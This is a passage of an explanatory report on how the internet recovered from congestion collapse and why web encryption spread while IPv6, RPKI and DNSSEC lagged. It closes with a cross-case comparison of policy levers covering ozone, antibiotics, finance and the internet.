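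Trading halts can also disrupt the markets they protect. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 American shares and funds. With so many shares halted, traders struggled to work out what the funds holding them were worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

### Panics contained, crises not shown to be rarer

Emergency lending and guarantees contained the major panics, but prevention should be graded separately, and for now its grade is "not redirected". The rules very probably made large banks sturdier, but the grade measures whether crises were prevented, and nobody can show that the rules have reduced their number. A deep recession in which banks stayed open without large-scale state support would provide better evidence.

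Price bands merit the rating "contained" for one narrower harm, trades at absurd prices, because they block such trades directly. But they depend on working software. In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the bands allowed Berkshire Hathaway shares worth more than $600,000 each to trade at $185.

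## How did the internet recover from congestion collapse without a central operator?

In October 1986 the internet began to suffer "congestion collapses", in which its links stayed busy but delivered very little useful data. Van Jacobson and Michael Karels, two researchers in Berkeley, changed how computers send data. Nobody could force senders to adopt the change, but it spread as part of a widely copied operating system. Some large companies have since switched to software that can take much more than an equal share of a link, but the internet has gone many years without another collapse.

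### How resending made congestion worse

The internet carries data in *packets*, small blocks that travel separately. Machines called routers pass each packet towards its destination. If packets reach a router faster than the next link can carry them, they wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the router drops any more that arrive. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes up for these losses by having the receiving computer acknowledge the packets it gets and the sender resend any that aren't acknowledged in time.

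In the first collapse, the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of text that had taken half a second to send would have taken nearly seven minutes. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the problem to the timers that controlled when computers would resend data.

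The TCP specification suggested that senders wait about twice the average round-trip time for an acknowledgement before resending a packet. Jacobson calculated that this was long enough only when the network's load was at most 30% of its capacity. During one collapse, the load on the Arpanet, the American research network from which the internet grew, was 75%. At that load, round-trip times should vary by a factor of sixteen. Senders therefore sent packets again while the originals were still in a queue. The unneeded copies used capacity, which lengthened the queues and caused more resending. In one test transfer, the sender transmitted almost everything at least twice and some of the data five times. As in the flash crash of 2010, each program worked as written, and the harm came from how the programs interacted.

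### Jacobson's remedy

In a revised version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels reported that routers commonly dropped 10% of incoming packets. They blamed the way programmers had implemented TCP, not the protocol itself. This made the problem much easier to fix, because a computer with improved software could still exchange data with an old one, so its owner could upgrade without waiting for anyone else.

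Jacobson and Karels made seven changes to TCP in Berkeley Unix, an operating system common in universities. One was a resend timer that accounted for the variation in round-trip times as well as their average, which nearly eliminated needless resending. Another was *slow start*, in which a computer sends one packet at first and doubles the number with each round trip. Previously, a computer on a fast local network could send eight packets at once, at 200 times the speed of the long-distance link ahead.

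The third important change, *congestion avoidance*, makes senders slow down when a packet is lost. On most paths fewer than 1% of packets were lost to damage, so a missing packet almost always meant a full queue. After a loss, the sender halves its limit on data in transit, then raises the limit by one packet per round trip until the next loss. (The 1988 version first dropped to a single packet and used slow start to climb back to half the old limit.) Routers already dropped packets when their queues were full, so nobody had to modify them.

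Jacobson tested congestion avoidance with four simultaneous transfers over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes of data per second.

| | Without congestion avoidance | With congestion avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packets that were resends | 4,000 of 11,000 | 89 of 8,281 |
| Speed of each transfer (kilobytes per second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Share of the link delivering new data | About 75% | Nearly all |

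This is good evidence that the remedy works when everyone uses it, but it doesn't show how well a computer with the new software would do when others still used the old software.

### Two users sharing a link

Senders that raise their rates slowly and halve them on congestion also end up with more equal shares, even if none of them knows how many others there are. Suppose two users share a link with a capacity of 100, one using 80 and the other 20. The link is full, so both lose packets and halve their rates, to 40 and 10. They then take up the freed 50 at the same pace, which brings them to 65 and 35.

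| Step | User A | User B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Each adds 25 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Each adds 25 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |

Suppose two users share a connection, one sending at a rate of 80 and the other at 20. Both halve their rates when the connection is congested, then recover by adding equal amounts. Halving cuts the difference between them in half, and adding equal amounts leaves it unchanged, so they approach 50 each. If they recovered by doubling instead, they would return to 80 and 20 every time. If they each reacted to congestion by giving up 10, they would have 70 and 10, and the difference would still be 60.

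The example assumes that both users lose packets at the same moment and have the same round-trip time. In practice, a user with a shorter round trip adds packets more often and ends up with a larger share of the capacity. Jacobson himself called his argument for halving "handwaving" and thought that the increase of one packet was almost certainly too large.

### Why did senders comply?

A sender that refuses to halve its rate after a loss gains at the expense of one that does. Suppose users A and B each have 50 units of capacity, and only A halves its rate. If they split the freed 25 units equally, A has 37.5 and B has 62.5. After another such round, A has about 28. Park's lecture slides, *Congestion Control*, give an example in which two users get 5 megabits per second each if both hold back and 3 each if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 1 and the other gets 9. This is a collective-action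 problem like the ten-actor example.

But much of the remedy also helped the senders who adopted it. When Jacobson added slow start to a single transfer between two machines, its speed rose from 7 to 16 kilobytes per second because it stopped wasting capacity on resends. Only halving the sending rate after packet loss helped others while slowing the sender, and it came in the same software as the improvements people wanted for themselves.

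Cheating may also have done less damage than Park's numbers suggest. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) modelled senders that each adjust their own behaviour to get the highest speed. They looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, the point at which no sender gains by changing alone. With Reno, an early successor to Jacobson's version of TCP, and routers that dropped packets only when their queues were full, the network was still reasonably efficient at that point. Reno often stalled after losing several packets at once, which put greedy senders at a disadvantage. Later versions recovered from losses more easily, and with these the equilibrium was very inefficient.

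By that analysis, the internet of 2002 was vulnerable to selfish senders, yet it didn't collapse, most likely because people kept the default settings. Cheating would have required them to rewrite the part of the operating system that contained TCP, which most people never touched. Berkeley Unix was therefore a chokepoint, where a few programmers could change the behaviour of everyone who copied their code.

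This explanation rests on indirect evidence, but it fits what happened later. The organizations that departed from the standard algorithms were companies with their own engineers and servers. Mishra, Sun and colleagues (2019) surveyed the 20,000 most popular websites and found that Akamai, which delivers content for other companies, ran its own variant on about 6% of them. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, found an undocumented family of algorithms on 6% of sites, including those of Apple and Hulu. The sender's software sets the pace of a download, so a company that runs a popular site can affect millions of connections by changing its own machines.

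The small size of the early internet is a weaker explanation. In November 1988 it had roughly 60,000 computers, mostly in universities and research laboratories, and the people who maintained its software knew each other. That probably helped the remedy spread quickly, but small size cannot explain why senders kept using the remedy after the internet grew to billions of users.

### Senders that take more than their share

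Google published an algorithm called BBR in 2016 and made it the default for YouTube. BBR sets its pace from estimates of the path's speed and delay, and doesn't treat a lost packet as a signal to slow down. Most other senders use CUBIC, which cuts the amount of data in transit by 30% after a loss.

Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, found that one BBR connection kept about 40% of a link when it competed with 16 CUBIC connections. An equal share would have been about 6%. The cause was a safety limit that caps BBR's data in transit at twice the product of its estimated speed and estimated delay.

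Suppose that the competitors' packets fill a share *p* of a long queue that holds *q* packets, and that the link carries *c* packets per second. BBR's speed is then (1 − *p*)*c*. To measure the delay, BBR briefly stops almost all sending, but it still has to wait for the competitors' packets, so its estimate is *pq*/*c*. Its limit is therefore:

2 × (1 − *p*)*c* × *pq*/*c* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

BBR keeps taking capacity until its own packets in the queue, (1 − *p*)*q*, reach that limit, which happens when *p* is one half. Its pauses for measurement reduce its average share to around 40%. The calculation does not depend on the number of competitors, so BBR takes the same share from sixteen competitors as from one.

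Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, dispute the accuracy of this model, mainly because it assumes that the queue is always full. In their model, BBR's advantage shrinks as more senders adopt it. They predict a stable mixture in which nobody could gain speed by switching between BBR and CUBIC. BBR's gain can also be small where capacity is plentiful. In tests on a fast campus network, *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (2025) measured downloads only about 5% faster with BBR than with CUBIC.

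So far the prediction has held up. In 2019, 22% of the most popular sites used BBR or a variant of it, and Mishra and Sun expected BBR to replace CUBIC. By 2024 BBR's share of sites had fallen, and *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) still describes CUBIC as the dominant algorithm. But the share of sites can understate BBR's share of traffic. The 22% in 2019 carried an estimated 40% or more of internet traffic.

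Researchers' measurements also put pressure on Google, which developed two new versions of BBR, partly to make it fairer to other senders. Google now uses the third version on all its sites. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the third version did 81% less harm to CUBIC in the conditions where the first had harmed it most. But it found little improvement on fast connections with long delays. In one test with short bursts of BBR traffic, a CUBIC connection took about as long to recover as before.

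Such unfairness may matter less than laboratory tests suggest. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) argue that congestion control algorithms seldom determine how capacity is shared today. Internet providers limit each customer to the speed they pay for and keep customers' traffic apart, and many keep spare capacity on the links between networks. Most transfers are too short to compete for capacity, and a video stream can use only a limited amount. Of 4,133 speed tests with enough data to analyse, all but 35 were limited by the application, the receiver or, probably, a mobile connection. Brown and colleagues present their argument as a hypothesis because such records cannot show what a more aggressive sender would have obtained.

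Their argument also concerns how senders divide capacity, not whether the internet could survive if every sender stopped slowing down. Mishra, Tiu and Leong think the long absence of collapses is probably due to well-behaved senders. Spare capacity and restraint have probably both helped, and no experiment on the whole internet could separate their effects. Congestion collapse counts as "contained" on the four-grade scale because the collapses stopped but a sender can still gain by slowing down less than others.

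### Rough consensus and running code

Jacobson presented slow start at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in February 1987. He adopted the rule of adding slowly and cutting sharply after hearing the computer scientist Raj Jain speak at another IETF meeting. The IETF, founded in January 1986, develops most of the internet's protocols. It has no formal members and reserves no seats for governments, and anyone can join a working group.

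The computer scientist David Clark summed up the Internet Engineering Task Force's method in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". The chair of a working group decides, without a vote, whether there is broad agreement and whether the group has dealt with the objections. Participants often hum to show support. "Running code" means that a proposal should come with working software, so engineers can find its faults before many people depend on it.

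The IETF cannot compel anyone to use its standards. It can only withhold its endorsement. For example, the IETF won't standardize the third version of BBR until it coexists better with CUBIC, but Google didn't need a standard to use BBR on its own sites.

### Why TCP/IP displaced OSI

The internet's protocols are known together as TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) handles addresses and routes, and TCP makes delivery reliable. Authority played some part in their spread. The US Defense Department funded the Arpanet, which permanently switched off its older protocol on 1 January 1983. Setting a common date solved the coordination problem, as it had when Swedish drivers switched to the right side of the road.

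In the 1980s TCP/IP had a rival with much stronger official support, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Two international standards bodies were developing it, backed by the European Community, national telephone administrations and major computer makers such as IBM. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), OSI's committees negotiated complete specifications between national delegations before anyone had built working versions. The committees made the standards very complex to satisfy competing interests, and manufacturers struggled to build products that worked together.

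Universities already used TCP/IP, and it became more useful as more people joined. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were organizing their work by email over TCP/IP. The rapid growth of the World Wide Web after 1993 ended any realistic chance of replacing TCP/IP, and American and European requirements to use OSI gradually disappeared. A few parts of OSI survived, including the format of the digital certificates that secure websites.

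It is hard to say how much of TCP/IP's success came from the IETF's methods and how much from its head start, which early working software and years of public funding both helped create. The outcome shows that official endorsement may not be enough to overcome a network effect. The same network effect later made TCP/IP's own weaknesses harder to fix, because security upgrades had to compete with versions already in wide use.

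### Do companies dominate the IETF?

Participants in the IETF formally speak for themselves, but technology companies pay some of them to contribute full-time, and people from a handful of companies have proposed many of the key protocols. Critics call this corporate capture. Others object to confrontational working habits that discourage non-profit organizations from taking part. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32 to 42% of the draft standards between 2010 and 2019.

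That figure shows that influence is concentrated, but it doesn't show that companies get the standards they want. The IETF also has unusual checks on its leaders. Ten volunteers, chosen at random from regular participants, appoint people to its main boards, mostly for two-year terms. Twenty eligible participants can petition to remove a board member, and removal requires a three-quarters majority of another randomly chosen committee. Bucknall and colleagues found no comparable way to remove the leaders of the most widely used protocol for AI agents.

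## Why did web encryption spread while other internet upgrades stalled?

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that delivers web pages, now carries nearly every page people load. A website could adopt it without waiting for anyone else, and from 2014 several organizations made it free, automatic and awkward to avoid. Upgrades to the internet's addresses, routing and domain names have spread more slowly, mainly because early adopters gain little until others follow.

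### A network built on trust

Most users of the early internet were academics who trusted each other, and its designers gave security little priority. Some people thought strong security was undesirable. Bucknall and colleagues quote the view that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky" to protect their privacy.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm deleted nothing, but it often installed new copies on computers that already had one, until they had no capacity for other work. It got in by guessing passwords, exploiting faults in common programs and using the access that computers allowed from trusted machines. Its targets ran versions of Berkeley Unix, the operating system that was spreading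 Jacobson's remedy for congestion, which shows that widely copied software can spread a weakness as widely as an improvement.

The protocols had weaknesses too. Around the same time, the researcher Steven Bellovin pointed out that TCP/IP had no way to verify where a packet came from, so an attacker could pose as a trusted computer. Fixing this meant changing the protocols themselves, and such a change may be useless until other computers adopt it.

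### Four upgrades compared

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so nobody in between can read or alter it. The site also presents a *certificate*, a file in which an organization trusted by browsers confirms that the site controls its domain name.

IPv6 is a newer version of the Internet Protocol with a practically unlimited supply of addresses. The older version, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion, too few for all the devices now online.

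RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) protects routing. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and for decades they accepted these announcements without checking them. In 2008, Pakistan's main telecom company announced a route to YouTube's addresses while trying to block the site within the country. The route spread abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. With RPKI, the holder of an address block signs a record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match.

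The domain name system converts names such as example.com into addresses. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to its answers, so an attacker cannot substitute a false address unnoticed.

| Upgrade | Who pays | Who benefits | Does it work before others adopt it? | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTTPS | Websites or their hosts | Visitors and the site | Yes, because browsers already support it | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome |
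| IPv6 | Network operators and websites | Mainly networks short of addresses | Partly, but adopters still need IPv4 | 40–50%, depending on the measurement |
| RPKI | Address holders sign, and networks check | Address holders and anyone trying to reach them | Only where other networks check | About 50% coverage |
| DNSSEC | Domain owners sign, and name-lookup services check | Visitors and domain owners | Only where lookup services check | Under 10% |

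These percentages are measured in different ways, so they show the broad contrast but not an exact ranking. For example, a popular site counts for more than a small one in page loads, while each domain counts once in the DNSSEC figures.

Signatures are useful only if someone checks them. Suppose half of all routes have signatures and half of all networks check them. If signing and checking are unrelated, RPKI protects only a quarter of the pairs of route and network. Early adopters gain little because almost no routes are signed and almost no networks check. RPKI could partly escape this problem because a few large carriers pass on much of the internet's traffic. Several of them began rejecting invalid routes around 2019 and 2020, which also helped the smaller networks that connect through them.

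DNSSEC has had no comparable boost worldwide, and a mistake in setting it up can make a site unreachable. But subsidies worked in the Netherlands and Sweden, where the organizations that run the national domains gave companies that sell domain names a discount for each signed name. Taejoong Chung and colleagues reported in 2017 that about half of .nl and .se names were signed, compared with about 1% of .com names. DNSSEC's low adoption elsewhere is therefore not purely a result of its design.

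IPv6 has a different difficulty. A computer that uses only IPv6 cannot exchange data directly with one that uses only IPv4, so adopters have to run both or pay for translation between them. They cannot stop paying for IPv4 until nearly everyone else has moved. Network operators can also make many devices share one IPv4 address, which makes it cheaper to wait.

IPv6 adoption has been gradual. The share of users reaching Google over IPv6 first hit 10% at the end of 2015 (Internet Society, *IPv6 usage hits 10%*, 2016), passed 40% in April 2022 (Ford, *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone*, 2022) and reached 50.1% on 28 March 2026 (Ford, 2026). The share grew by nearly 5 percentage points a year up to 2022 and by about 2.6 points a year after that.

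Those figures cover only Google users, and APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) notes that adoption is uneven around the world. APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts the global figure at 43%, and the network company Cloudflare puts it at 40%, according to Shopifreaks' *Google data shows IPv6 carried 50.1% of internet traffic* (2026).

### Why most websites went without encryption

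The browser company Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords, and it became a standard browser feature. This solved half of the coordination problem, because a site that switched could rely on its visitors' browsers to support it. The payment card industry required encryption for transactions, but newspapers and blogs faced no comparable requirement. A blog's owner would have had to pay for encryption that mainly protected the blog's readers.

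Setting up HTTPS was expensive and tedious. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a single-site certificate. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install it and had to repeat the process when it expired. Advertising was another obstacle. A page that used HTTPS could not embed content from sites that didn't, so publishers whose advertising networks lacked encryption had to find new ones, according to The Intercept (2014).

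In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) describes an industry-wide "encryption rush" that followed. YouTube moved to HTTPS in 2014 and Wikipedia in 2015. Cloudflare, which sits between many websites and their visitors, began offering HTTPS to all its customers in late 2014. But many smaller sites still faced the cost and paperwork of adopting HTTPS.

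### Free certificates

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. Its founders came from the browser maker Mozilla, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan. It issues free certificates, and its software automatically proves that the applicant controls the domain, installs the certificate and renews it. The certificates last only 90 days, which gives owners a reason to automate renewal. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other issuers combined, although the nonprofit behind it had spent only about $3 million in 2018.

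Browsers accepted the new certificates immediately because an established issuer, IdenTrust, had agreed to vouch for them. The failure of a rival scheme called DANE shows why this mattered. DANE, published in 2012, would have let sites prove their identity through DNSSEC, also without buying a certificate. Sites and browsers each had no reason to adopt it until the other did, so neither did. Aas and colleagues consider this the main reason it failed. They founded Let's Encrypt, so they are hardly neutral, and DANE had other faults too, but the comparison is still useful because the two schemes had the same aim and launched only three years apart.

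Hosting companies, which run websites for their owners, then adopted Let's Encrypt in bulk. By September 2016, three of them, Automattic (which runs WordPress.com), Shopify and OVH, accounted for 47% of the domains with its certificates, and their customers got encryption without having to ask for it.

A comparison of hosts suggests that this default mattered. For *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) scanned a million leading sites in August 2017. Outside the top 10,000, HTTPS worked on 81% of sites at Cloudflare, which turned it on automatically at no charge. The share was 24% at GoDaddy, which charged extra for it on some plans, and 25% among sites that ran their own servers. Sites whose server software worked with Let's Encrypt's installation tool were no more likely to use HTTPS than other sites. Automatic activation by the host seems to have increased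 adoption more than a free tool that someone had to run.

The comparison doesn't prove that the default caused the difference, because owners who care about security may choose different hosts. OVH also switched HTTPS on automatically for new sites, yet only 49% of its smaller sites had it.

### Browser warnings and a federal deadline

Browser makers gave site owners other reasons to switch. They reserved some new features for encrypted pages, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people entering passwords or card numbers on unencrypted ones. In July 2018 Chrome started labelling every unencrypted page "not secure". Google later called the label insufficient because many people don't notice it, according to 9to5Google's *Google says 5-10% of web traffic still HTTP*. The label may still have influenced site owners, who had reason to worry about customers who did.

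The US government instead ordered federal agencies in June 2015 to move all their public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016 (Scott, *HTTPS Everywhere for Government*, 2015). A public dashboard showed which agencies had complied. The share of main executive-branch domains supporting HTTPS rose from about 30% to about 75% in eighteen months, according to 18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017). But in January 2017, after the deadline, 31% of some 1,200 monitored government domains had still not completed the switch (GCN, 2017).

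### How far can the causes be separated?

The table shows how the share of page loads using HTTPS in Chrome changed as these measures arrived. The ranges reflect differences between operating systems.

| Date | Page loads using HTTPS | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 30–45% | Federal order in June, Let's Encrypt in December |
| November 2016 | More than 50% on desktop computers | Federal deadline at the end of December |
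| May 2019 | 72–95% | Password warnings since early 2017, "not secure" label since July 2018 |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | No major new measure |

The evidence is strongest for the federal order. Government sites started at about the same level as the rest of the web but then improved much faster. Felt, Barnes and colleagues report in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that support among the top million sites rose only from 30% to 40% between April 2016 and February 2017. Adoption by agencies also jumped in December 2016, just before the deadline. Although 18F, the federal technology office that evaluated the policy, had promoted it, the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. But the order covered only a tiny part of the web, so its direct effect on global adoption was small.

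Let's Encrypt explains more of the growth in encrypted sites than in encrypted page loads. In 2019 its certificates protected only 3.6% of the secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version, because the busiest sites mostly bought certificates elsewhere. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) found that Google and Facebook alone accounted for around 65% of the encrypted data in the network traffic it analysed from 2016. A few companies' decisions could therefore change the page-load figures sharply while most small sites remained unencrypted.

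Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among large sites to public demand and to the features that browsers reserved for HTTPS, and the growth among small sites to Let's Encrypt and hosting platforms. This fits the evidence, but it is their judgement rather than a statistical estimate, and most of them worked for browser makers. Some sites would have switched anyway. The number of leading sites with certificates had already grown by 23% in 2012–2013, and three-quarters of the consistently popular sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019 had earlier used another issuer's certificate.

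Google (2016) reported that more than half of desktop page loads in Chrome were already encrypted when the warnings began, so the warnings cannot explain the early growth. They could have contributed to the later growth, but free certificates were spreading over the same years.

Warnings may also depend on earlier adoption. When most pages lacked encryption, a full-page warning for each one would have made a browser almost unusable. By October 2025, such warnings had become practical. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as home routers and company networks, which still cannot easily get a trusted certificate.

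### Google's and Yahoo's rules for bulk email

Email has a similar weakness, because its original protocol lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. Engineers developed three remedies. SPF lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a signature to each message, and DMARC checks that these match the visible sender and specifies how the recipient's provider should handle the message if they don't. All three had existed for about a decade or longer, but many senders had not set them up.

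In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Marketing messages also needed a one-click way to unsubscribe, and senders had to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Those that didn't comply risked having their mail delayed, rejected or sent to the spam folder. Every company that depends on email needs to reach Gmail users, so the rule worked much like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions.

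Google reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. The figure comes from the company that made the rule, and there was no comparison group. But an earlier, weaker Google requirement was also followed by a fall, which the company put at 75%, and that makes coincidence less likely.

A drop in unauthenticated messages doesn't necessarily mean less fraud, because a criminal can register a new domain and authenticate it correctly. Senders can also comply with the rule using a DMARC setting that asks recipients to take no action against forged messages, which leaves their domains easy to imitate.

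### Dependence on a few dominant firms

Google makes the most widely used browser and runs the largest search engine, the largest video site and one of the largest email services. Measures like these might be impossible in a system without firms this powerful, but such firms can also use their power for their own benefit.

Browser makers can even drive websites away from a certificate issuer. In 2017 they decided to stop trusting certificates from Symantec, then a major issuer, because it had repeatedly broken the rules. Among 141,000 popular sites that Aas and colleagues tracked, the number using Symantec's GeoTrust brand fell from 10,702 in January 2018 to 382 a year later. In this case the penalty protected the public. But Google also had a commercial interest in encryption, which stops internet providers from profiling their customers' browsing and inserting their own advertisements.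 Encryption doesn't stop Google from collecting data on sites that use its services.

Defenders reply that open standards limit what dominant firms can do. The IETF has standardized the protocol that Let's Encrypt uses to issue certificates, so competitors can offer the same service and a site can change issuer without its visitors noticing. Bulk senders can meet the email rules without buying anything from Google or Yahoo. Google's influence also has limits. Google has offered its main services over IPv6 since 2012, but it cannot replace other companies' network equipment.

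This reply is only partly convincing. Open standards make it harder for a firm to lock others into its own products, but they don't determine who must comply, by when or with what penalty. Google and Yahoo set the terms of their email rules themselves, and Google deployed BBR without waiting for a standard. The main remaining protection is that people can switch browsers or email providers, but this protection is weak when most of them keep the default.

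### Grading the internet case

The exposure of web traffic to eavesdropping and tampering is graded "reversed" on the four-grade scale. In 2015, about two decades after HTTPS became available, more than half of page loads were still unencrypted. By 2020, only a few percent were. The grade applies to the measures as a group, and the reaction to Snowden's leaks also contributed to the change. The grade doesn't cover online fraud, since by some estimates more than half of *phishing* sites, which trick people into revealing passwords, now use HTTPS.

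The address shortage and forged domain-name answers both get the grade "not redirected". IPv6 has probably eased the shortage, but so has address sharing, and nobody has shown how much worse the shortage would be without IPv6. DNSSEC covers too few domains to have reduced forgery much globally. Fraudulent email gets the same grade for now, because Google's results measure authentication, not fraud.

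RPKI's effect is harder to judge. Where large carriers reject invalid routes, it probably limits the spread of accidents like the one in Pakistan. But it checks only which network claims to be the destination, so an attacker can still forge the rest of the route, and coverage figures don't measure how often traffic is misrouted. Forged routes also leave a gap in HTTPS, because an attacker who diverts traffic while an issuer is checking who controls a domain can obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's site.

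## Which levers worked across the cases, and how often do such efforts succeed?

Penalties for staying out and changed default settings worked best across the four cases, but both depended on a few actors who controlled something that many others needed. Measurement rarely changed behaviour much unless an order or a penalty came with it. The four cases make steering look easier than it usually is. In a review of 224 studies of treaties, only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims.

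| Case | Structure of the problem | Main levers | Grade | Time from warning to effect | Still unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone | Collective action between countries | Trade restrictions, payments, substitutes, limits that members could tighten | Reversed | About 26 years (1974 to about 2000) | Feedstock leaks, unexplained HFC-23 |
| Antibiotics | Collective action, plus evolution | Farm bans and limits, hospital targets, feedback to doctors | Reversed in some places, not redirected worldwide | 1–2 years for colistin in China; no visible global effect 81 years after Fleming's warning | Rising resistance, few new drugs |
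| Finance | Coordination in a run, risk-taking between runs | Emergency loans, guarantees, capital rules | Panics contained, prevention not redirected | Days to weeks in a panic | Moral hazard, risky lending outside banks |
| Internet | Collective action for congestion, coordination for new protocols | Default software, free certificates, browser warnings | Congestion contained, web encryption reversed, addresses and domain names not redirected | About 2 years to a remedy for congestion; about 7 from the Snowden leaks to near-universal web encryption | Address shortage, forged routes and domain names |

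The times partly reflect how fast each system can change. Governments took 13 years after the first warning about CFCs to agree on a treaty. Levels of the chemicals over Antarctica then took about another 13 years to peak, and no lever could have sped that up much.

### Penalties and payments

Penalties for outsiders worked when the outsiders needed access to particular markets or users. South Korea needed American and European buyers for its electronics, Japanese banks needed to operate in London and New York, and companies that send bulk email need to reach Gmail users. The ozone treaty's procedures for its own members were milder. According to the World Bank, they concentrate on helping countries that miss their targets, with punishment only in extreme cases. Struggling members therefore had little reason to leave.

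International commitments on antibiotic resistance include no such penalty, and one would be hard to design. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that countries in trade agreements exchange concessions, so each has an interest in the other's compliance. Antibiotics offer no equivalent, because a country gains nothing by overprescribing in response to another's overprescribing. A penalty would have to come from another field, such as restrictions on imported meat, and such pressure is unpredictable. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (2025), which covers 37 studies, notes that after almost four decades researchers still disagree about what makes sanctions succeed.

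Payments drew countries into the ozone treaty when penalties alone might not have. *International Ozone Policies* (2012) treats the method of persuading developing countries to join as one of the treaty's main innovations. Discounts also increased the use of signed domain names in the Netherlands and Sweden.

A payment can be temporary if it funds a change that the recipient has no reason to reverse, such as a factory's conversion to a CFC substitute. But a factory never benefits from destroying HFC-23, so someone has to keep paying it to do so or keep checking that it does, as the rise in unreported emissions after the carbon credits ended suggests.

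### Substitutes and defaults

A cheap enough substitute can make a treaty almost unnecessary. Electronics firms that learned to clean circuit boards with water saved money, and free certificates removed the main expense of web encryption. Antibiotics are harder to replace because bacteria can evolve resistance to the new drug too. In finance, substitution weakened regulation as American mortgage lending moved from banks to less regulated lenders. Some substitutes, such as HFCs, cause harm of their own.

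Changing a default takes little effort and needs no agreement from the people it affects. Jacobson's fix for network congestion spread as part of an operating system that universities were already installing, and Cloudflare switched on encryption for customers who had not asked for it. But a default lasts only while users have little to gain by changing it. Companies with their own engineers have replaced the standard congestion software when they saw an advantage in doing so. Defaults mattered less in the other three cases, where manufacturers, doctors and bankers made the decisions and had strong reasons to choose for themselves.

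### Measurement, backstops and rules that can change

Air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11 production that no government had reported. English hospitals cut MRSA infections while the government published each hospital's figures, and American agencies adopted encryption while a public dashboard tracked them, but both were also under orders to do so. Measurement alone has a weaker record. Letters comparing English doctors with their neighbours, which carried no penalty, cut prescriptions by about 3%. Scientists have known for years that HFC-23 emissions far exceed the reported figures, and they still do. Google is a partial exception, since it made its congestion software fairer after researchers published their tests, with no regulator involved.

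Emergency backstops exist almost only in finance, where a central bank can create money within hours. Ozone depletion has no equivalent, because nobody can replace the ozone layer on demand. The nearest equivalent in medicine is an antibiotic that doctors hold in reserve, which becomes less effective the more they use it.

The ozone treaty shows the value of rules that members can tighten, because its original limits were far too weak. *A treaty that actually works on climate change* (Brack, 2016) describes how it was later used against global warming. *How to Design an Effective Plastics Treaty in the Face of Uncertainty* (Global Observatory, 2025) argues for building similar procedures into a plastics treaty from the start, because even a strong first agreement will face scientific and political surprises.

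But flexibility has drawbacks. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, reviewed 147 articles from one journal and found disagreement about whether it makes treaties more effective. Some researchers consider a treaty more effective if it is difficult to amend, but a treaty that is too difficult to amend is likely to fail when the problem changes quickly. The ozone treaty combined the two approaches, with quick adjustments and slow amendments. Easy revision can also weaken rules, as it did when the Federal Reserve changed bank requirements.

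### How much central control was there?

No authority controlled the whole system in any of the four cases, but many of the successes came from actors with nearly complete control over part of it. China's government could withdraw colistin from every farm in the country. The British government could set targets for the hospitals it funded, and Roosevelt could close every American bank. Only the Federal Reserve can create dollars. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a few browser makers decide which certificates nearly everyone's computer accepts.

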